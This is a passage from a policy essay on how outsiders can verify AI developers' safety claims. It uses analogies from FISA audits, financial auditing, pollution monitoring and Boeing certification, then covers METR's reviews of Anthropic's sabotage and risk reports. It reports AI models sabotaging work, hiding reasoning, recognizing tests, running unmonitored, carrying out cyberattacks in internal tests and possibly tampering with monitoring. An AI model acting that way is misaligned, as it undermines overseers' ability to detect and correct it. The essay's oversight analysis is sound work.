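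One politically sensitive case might have been unusual, so Horowitz's office looked at others. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim in an application. In March 2020 the office reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them. The other 25 all had apparent errors or inadequately supported claims, with an average of about 20 per application and roughly 65 in the worst one.

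Many of those errors were minor, such as wrong dates. The Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications and counted 209 errors, only four of which it considered material, though it was judging its own work. Even by its count, the judges had been relying on a checking procedure that agents often did not follow, and nobody in the courtroom had a reason to point this out.

Even an independent, well-qualified external reviewer who reads only a developer's risk report is in much the same position as these judges. As a partial remedy, the reviewer could use Horowitz's method, picking factual claims from the report at random and asking for the test log or document behind each one. If one claim in twenty had no support, a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This wouldn't catch evidence that the developer left out of the report, as the FBI left out evidence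 about Page. To find omitted evidence, the reviewer needs to search the company's files or talk to staff, and it would help to pay someone to argue against releasing the model.

### Secret tests of what Claude knows about nuclear weapons

Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA specialists test whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Much of what they know is classified by law, so a private company could not run a realistic test alone.

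In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed its partnership with NNSA and said that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own, did not publish the results of the government's, and received only high-level metrics and guidance from NNSA. Anthropic's reviewers therefore defer to NNSA when they approve a model, and outsiders defer to those reviewers.

There are good reasons to defer to NNSA here. It doesn't profit from a model's sales, it tests the model itself instead of reading the company's account, and it has information and expertise that few people outside government have. But outsiders can't tell how long the specialists spent, which version they tested, or whether Anthropic followed all their advice.

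If the agency announced results only when a model did badly at weapons questions, people would soon work out what its silence about another model meant, and the wrong people would know which model to try. Never publishing results avoids this problem. But avoiding it doesn't require a system card to omit the number of hours of testing, whether NNSA tested the final version, or whether the company adopted every safeguard the agency recommended before release.

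Results for safeguards are easier to publish than results for dangerous abilities. Anthropic and NNSA built a filter to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter caught about 95 percent of the harmful prompts in an early test, with no false alarms. The test used a few hundred artificial prompts, so it is only modest evidence of how well the filter works against real users trying to get past it. Outsiders can make that criticism because Anthropic published both the result and the method.

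### The federal review of new models

NNSA's work covers one narrow danger. In June 2026 the federal government began building a review of models' hacking abilities, and this time it kept the rules secret as well as the results.

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2 and gave officials 60 days to carry out its main provisions on new models. They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The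 developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses.

Trump specified that these provisions do not authorize a mandatory license for new models. The order's threshold determines which models the review covers, not which are safe enough to release, and the benchmarks concern only hacking. A developer that tells the public "the government reviewed our model" would therefore not be claiming that officials approved it or checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

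The government has had more influence in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

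CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had published reports on the models it reviewed, so the public could read some of the government's earlier findings. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause those reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

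There are good reasons to classify the benchmark tasks. Developers could train models on published ones, and a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would interest foreign hackers. The case for a secret threshold is weaker. Knowing that a model must complete 12 of 40 secret tasks would not help anyone attack a network, though a developer might try to keep its model just below the threshold to avoid review.

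Neither reason covers the framework itself, which contains the rules for dealing with companies. Trump's order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and policy experts expected to read it. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official said the administration would not "broadcast" documents to the whole world merely because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites sources who said only participating companies would get the details.

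Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it appears to apply to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Officials from several agencies would review versions close to launch. The framework does not appear to cover models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

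People on opposing sides of the regulation debate objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, complained of licensing behind closed doors. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that took part.

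In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that some details have to stay classified to keep them from attackers, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. A second opinion is meant to let people trust a developer's claims, and Londoño argues that a review by unknown evaluators using unknown criteria can't do that. It also leaves people free to suspect that a model passed because of its maker's political connections. This is a fair objection even if the evaluators are excellent. The secrecy would also fail Dennis Thompson's test, since the government has never openly defended a rule for what it keeps secret here.

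The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted the framework, the names of those taking part and the legal basis for the review. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two participants in the discussions.

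The group then narrowed its request, and on October 30 the government answered that it would release none of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. It had to list and describe the records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice |
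| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | The confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The argument for withholding the partners' names is reasonable. The government says it drew the names from the developers' confidential customer lists, and a bank or power company with early access to a powerful hacking tool could become a target for thieves. But five weeks before officials finished the written rules, they were already telling developers which partners they had cleared.

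It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret. In its letter, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August the White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified. Some passages may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified them later. Either way, Trump's order already publicly describes the framework's purpose, yet the government maintains that it can't safely release anything more.

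Congress could replace this arrangement. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make an NSA review mandatory and add penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This would give the reviewers more power without necessarily letting the public see more. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan and others, would instead put a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Six companies promised independent audits in an accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, but the accord did not make the framework public.

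As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The Supreme Court discouraged private review of secret documents by judges in Reynolds, but the Freedom of Information Act allows it. Under the Act, a court may also order the government to release whatever it can safely separate from the secrets. Reading seven pages would take a judge only a few minutes.

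## What makes an audit opinion trustworthy without its working papers

Investors rely on evidence they can't see. Every year a public company publishes its accounts along with an opinion from an outside accounting firm. In a few pages, the firm states whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. It keeps private its working papers, which record what the auditors checked, what they found and how they settled their doubts.

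Suppose a company reports $500 million in cash. The auditors write directly to its banks, compare the replies with the company's books and file both. Investors never see the banks' letters, but they have four reasons to accept the opinion anyway:

1. Criteria: neither the company nor its auditor decides what counts as correct. An independent board writes American accounting rules, so "cash" means the same thing at every company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditing listed companies.
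2. Access: British law gives auditors a right to see the company's books, and American rules forbid executives to mislead them. If a company won't let its auditors contact a bank, they can refuse to give a clean opinion.
3. Liability: investors can sue over a false opinion. If an American company sells shares using audited accounts that turn out to be wrong, its auditor may have to show that it investigated reasonably.
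4. Inspection: PCAOB inspectors read the working papers for a selection of audits. They inspect the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

Investors also get the accounts. They can use the company's reported debts, revenue and accounting methods to decide whether the shares are worth buying, which the audit opinion doesn't cover. An AI developer that publishes only its approval is more like a company that publishes a clean audit opinion without the accounts.

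The developer's reviewers resemble internal auditors more than external ones. Internal auditors are employees of the company they audit, who check whether its staff follow procedures and usually report to a committee of the board. External auditors work for a separate firm and write their opinion for shareholders.

Internal auditors are sometimes better than external ones at finding problems. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at the telecoms company WorldCom uncovered $3.8 billion in disguised expenses that the external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. But outsiders can't count on hearing what internal auditors find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of AI developers, concludes that internal audit is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

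### How Wirecard got clean opinions

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth more than €20 billion at its peak in 2018. It claimed that partner companies in Asia earned it large profits and that a trustee kept the proceeds in bank accounts in Singapore. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, gave Wirecard clean audit opinions for years.

Asking the Singapore bank whether it held the money was the obvious check, but the Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask it directly. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself.

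After the newspaper published evidence of fake sales, Wirecard hired another large firm, KPMG, for a special audit and published its report in April 2020. KPMG explained which records it had asked for and not received, and why it could not tell whether the Asian profits were real. The shares fell by about a quarter that day. In June, two banks in the Philippines disowned documents saying they now held €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money. EY refused to approve the latest accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

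Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard and the American energy company Enron to illustrate what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That explanation doesn't fit Wirecard well. Its auditor, EY, had revenue of about $36 billion a year worldwide and could easily have survived losing one client, though the partners in charge of the audit may have had more to lose.

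EY seems to have failed mainly by not using the access it had. The other protections were also weak. German law at the time capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million. The German financial regulator had temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. The country's audit regulator punished EY only in 2023, with a €500,000 fine and a two-year ban on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. Investors learned more from KPMG's account of what it could not confirm than from EY's years of clean opinions.

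### What inspectors find in the working papers

Wirecard was an extreme case. The PCAOB's inspections give a better idea of how often auditors sign an opinion without enough evidence. When inspectors find such an audit, they list it in Part I.A of their public report on the audit firm, without naming the client.

In reports published in August 2026, inspectors found this problem in 8 percent of the audits they examined at the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) during 2025, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The rates were much higher at the next two firms, BDO (34 percent) and Grant Thornton (33 percent). Across all the firms inspected, the rate was 39 percent in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). In October 2026,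 PCAOB staff reported that audits had improved again in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

Inspectors choose audits largely because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even if the auditors in the earlier example never wrote to the banks, the $500 million might still be there. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the profession's own association, the Center for Audit Quality, adds that inspection findings show how well firms comply with standards and are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Still, investors in the companies with deficient audits had been relying on an assurance that the auditors had not done enough work to support.

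The fall to 8 percent may not be entirely real. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, writes that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. He puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 percent, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

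Kramer suspects that the regulator, the PCAOB, has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced almost all of its board and cut its budget. Accounting firms can privately challenge draft findings, first to the board and then to the SEC, so some findings may have been dropped before publication. Kramer has no direct evidence of this and admits to speculating. Other figures are consistent with a more lenient regulator. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary actions over audits before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024.

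Investors accept an audit opinion without its working papers because a regulator checks the auditor, but they can't see the regulator's working papers either. The law keeps the regulator's draft reports and the audit firms' objections confidential, so if inspectors report fewer problems, investors can't tell whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become less strict.

### An experiment with who chooses and pays the auditor

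Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement, working for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor who would visit three times a year, measure their air and water pollution, and send the results to the regulator. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

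The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace them.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool instead of money from the plant.
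- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned about $700.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also sent engineers to some of those plants near the end of the second year. Auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The engineers found 59 percent over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers', which suggests that many auditors wrote down a number that would pass.

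Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Such reports were about 80 percent less common under the new rules. The engineers' readings also allow a rough estimate of the false approval rate, which is the share of readings that should have failed but that auditors passed. It was about two-thirds under the old rules and about one in seven under the new ones.

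About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit, since it mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

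Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee, the repeat checks or the accuracy bonus each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms.

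The researchers suspect that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If nobody had checked their work, auditors might have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. Plants could still have hired the most lenient auditors if checks had been the only change. An AI developer that paid its evaluators through an independent fund but still chose them itself might therefore gain much less than the Gujarat results suggest.

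Auditors in Gujarat were also easy to check, because an engineer could return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team could similarly rerun an AI developer's filter on 1,000 harmful requests, but it could not determine whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because no law sets a limit.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

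Even a government approval can rest largely on the company's own judgment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do everything itself, but the company pays their salaries.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 under this system. The plane had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set MCAS off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

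In their final report in September 2020, investigators for the House Transportation Committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of such pressure in the 737 MAX program.

Several findings concerned information that had not reached the right people at the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Safety guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the test result with the FAA. It also greatly increased how far MCAS could move the plane's tail. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, key FAA certification engineers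 did not know about the change.

The House investigators also described a 2013 plan to present MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system. Boeing staff had noted that calling MCAS new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

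Delegation was only one cause of the crashes. Indonesian investigators also blamed maintenance and the crew's response for the Lion Air accident, and the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. But airlines and passengers who trusted the FAA's approval were relying on Boeing employees more than most of them realized. If a government announces it has approved an AI model, outsiders should ask whether officials tested the model themselves, as NNSA's nuclear specialists do, or read the developer's account of its own tests.

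### A proposal for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues want to adapt these arrangements to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

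The auditors would examine the whole company instead of one model. That includes unreleased models, the computers that run them, and how people make decisions. An accurate audit of a public product could still miss a more dangerous model inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, came from an internal test.

An audit could provide one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates and costs in the table are the proposal's rough estimates from January 2026.

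| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a system, and some internal information about it | Differences between what the company writes and what it does, and any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the inner workings of key systems, with unredacted safety arguments, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
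| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision and interview all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

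The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In the invented trial with forty novices, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model and read the developer's description of the trial. An AAL-2 auditor could also open the records, rerun the filter test and confirm that the reviewers had set the 10-point limit beforehand. An AAL-3 auditor would have a much better chance of finding a second trial, with less favorable results, that the developer had not mentioned.

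Payment for an audit could not depend on its result at any level. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and audit firms would have to disclose conflicts of interest, avoid relying heavily on one client and keep consulting separate from auditing. People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. At lower levels the developer could still pay, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems elsewhere, and they want alternatives urgently.

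Few people are qualified, and many of them own shares in AI companies, so the proposal lets some experts with conflicts of interest help in narrower roles. Several people who wrote it work for organizations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these groups could gain work if the idea succeeds. That is a reason to examine the cost estimates carefully, but it doesn't weaken the argument for outside checks.

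The company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary of the scope, level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that any summary the company published was fair. SB 53 has no such check on a developer's summaries.

### Which of the four supports exist for AI

Developers mostly decide how much access private auditors get. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives outside auditors a right to see a developer's records, though the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Elsewhere, auditors could discourage refusals even without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company denies access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst and say so, much as financial auditors withhold a clean opinion. This works only if the company can't stop the auditors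 from publishing.

Liability is weaker still. SB 53 penalizes a developer's false statements, but not an evaluator who carelessly endorses them. Brundage and colleagues also worry that liability could deter small evaluators from taking on the most dangerous systems, since a developer that disliked an honest result might sue, or claims might far exceed the evaluator's fee. They propose legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm. That seems sensible for honest mistakes, but an evaluator who never ran the tests it reported should not get the same protection.

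Nobody inspects AI evaluators the way the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. The proposal calls for a similar nonprofit body that would set standards, check audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might have a second auditor repeat some of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The PCAOB's troubles since 2025 show how much such a body depends on the government above it. Brundage and colleagues anticipated the danger of this dependence and suggested letting several governments appoint and remove board members.

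Of the things that support an audit opinion, the criteria are the hardest to establish. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because readers know which rules the company had to follow. An AI auditor who called a model "acceptably safe" would be applying a standard that readers couldn't look up. If the auditor used the developer's own framework instead, the opinion would show only that the company had followed its own rules. Even what those rules require can be hard to agree on, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Critics can reasonably argue that audits without agreed criteria would make weak standards look official.

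Brundage and colleagues concede that no audit criteria are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. They say auditors can start with laws, international standards, industry practice and companies' promises, and have experts fill the gaps. They would keep the goals of an audit stable and change the tests as AI changes. They also mention, without committing to it, a proposal for governments to set the maximum acceptable risk and let private bodies find ways to stay below it.

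Their reply works better for facts than for the final judgment. An auditor doesn't need an agreed standard of safety to confirm how many novices succeeded in the invented trial, or that the filter on the released product is the one the developer tested. But the auditor has no accepted rule for judging whether 10 percentage points was the right limit. An honest auditor would vouch for the facts and leave the limit open to argument, and outsiders can argue about the limit only if the developer publishes it.

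## What outside reviewers of AI developers saw and could publish

State law gives outside evaluators no right to see a developer's records, but some have read developers' confidential safety arguments and published an opinion. METR, a nonprofit, reviewed four of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR usually told readers what it had seen in private and how that affected its opinion, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic's public text gave them the right impression.

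### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for duties it might take on later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A model might, for example, plant hidden flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

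For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the unredacted report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, and samples from the company's tests of the model's behavior. METR's team also saw the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which its agreement would depend. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently hide a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic had not directly trained the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. METR asked the company to let employees read the answers, and got permission to interview people who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but had completed only one interview by publication.

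In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad behavior. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was lying, but it found the mistake only after an outside reviewer asked a follow-up question. No outsider could have asked that question after reading an approval that gave no reasons.

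METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning almost automatically, without writing any of it down, though METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had addressed many of the others by revising its report, so the public got a better argument as well as a second opinion on it.

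Anthropic's private estimate of how much computing had gone into Opus 4 supported METR's view of the model's limits, although METR couldn't verify the figure directly. But the corrected answer about training pressure, also private, gave METR more reason to doubt that the model's reasoning could be trusted.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR considered what kind of material the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts were fair given the public's interest, and whether any of them affected a point on which METR disagreed. It found the cuts relatively small and justified on balance, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Outsiders couldn't read the missing passages, but they knew that these mostly concerned training methods and research, and that METR, which had no stake in Anthropic's sales, thought competitors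 could plausibly use them.

### Two arguments about Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had redacted. They thought publishing them would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

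More of the important information was in private messages, which Anthropic didn't need to redact because they were never in the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers made Anthropic's case look stronger. For example, METR had a significant concern that Anthropic hadn't adequately explained whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of automated scans and a human check, and METR downgraded the concern to a minor one. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, but a basic human check suggested that these were no worse than the rest.

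Other answers made the case look weaker. Anthropic relied partly on the good behavior of the previous model, Opus 4.5. After learning privately how much the training had changed, METR thought the two models might be too different for that behavior to offer strong assurance.

Anthropic published the results of a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught.

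METR also objected to how Anthropic described a staff survey, a description anyone could have checked against the model's system card. According to the risk report, none of 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. But Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that three of them first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first or felt pressure to change their answers.

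Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no from the start, the result would be weak evidence. At 95 percent confidence, up to about 17 percent of the staff could still have disagreed.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's case. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted one missing response as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

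METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough to pose a greater risk. A summary that mentioned only METR's agreement would be true, but it would leave out the finding that Anthropic had not made its case.

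The evidence that persuaded METR came after the release. METR had made a similar point in March, writing that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The people who approved the model had no such experience to draw on. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that the decision turned out well, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

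The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see. METR mentions internal suites of research tests and internal monitoring for signs that progress was speeding up. A reader who checked only for redactions would have missed this reliance on unpublished evidence. California's law has the same gap, since it requires developers to explain redactions but not omissions.

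Anthropic planned to revise both reports in response, so METR published two versions of each review, one of the original argument and one of the expected revision. It recommended the version on the original argument. If METR had published only the other version, outsiders would have seen the repaired argument but not the one that Anthropic's own reviewers had accepted.

### The risk report of August 2026

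Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page document in which the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. Although no law required a public report on Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also disclosed that its staff were using it heavily.

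Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims and gives a rough likelihood for most of them, which helps outsiders find the weakest ones. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends mostly on the first judgment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

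The document also includes a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, the model family that the argument is about. Approval from Claude should not reassure anyone, because a model that was hiding something would also approve. Publishing the review is still useful because people can check whether its specific objections are right without trusting Claude.

Anthropic also reported failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In May 2025, it first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months later. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including one instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without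 monitoring or restrictions. It also lists the training pressure on written reasoning, which Anthropic had underestimated in its answer to METR a year earlier.

Disclosing these gaps makes the rest of the document more believable, because a company that wanted only to look safe would have left them out. The gaps are also a reason to doubt an internal approval from the same period, because the reviewers who gave it may not have known about them either.

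Anthropic was less open about how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its warning threshold for this is roughly double the pace of progress before AI began to help. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public report that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

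The two versions don't contradict each other, and Anthropic admitted in the public one that it was less confident than before. But a reader of the public version would naturally have imagined a figure like 1.5. The public wording is vague in the same way as "slightly better" in the invented trial with forty novices.

### METR's reviews of that report

METR covered the report in two reviews, with very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version and called their October review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.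 They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

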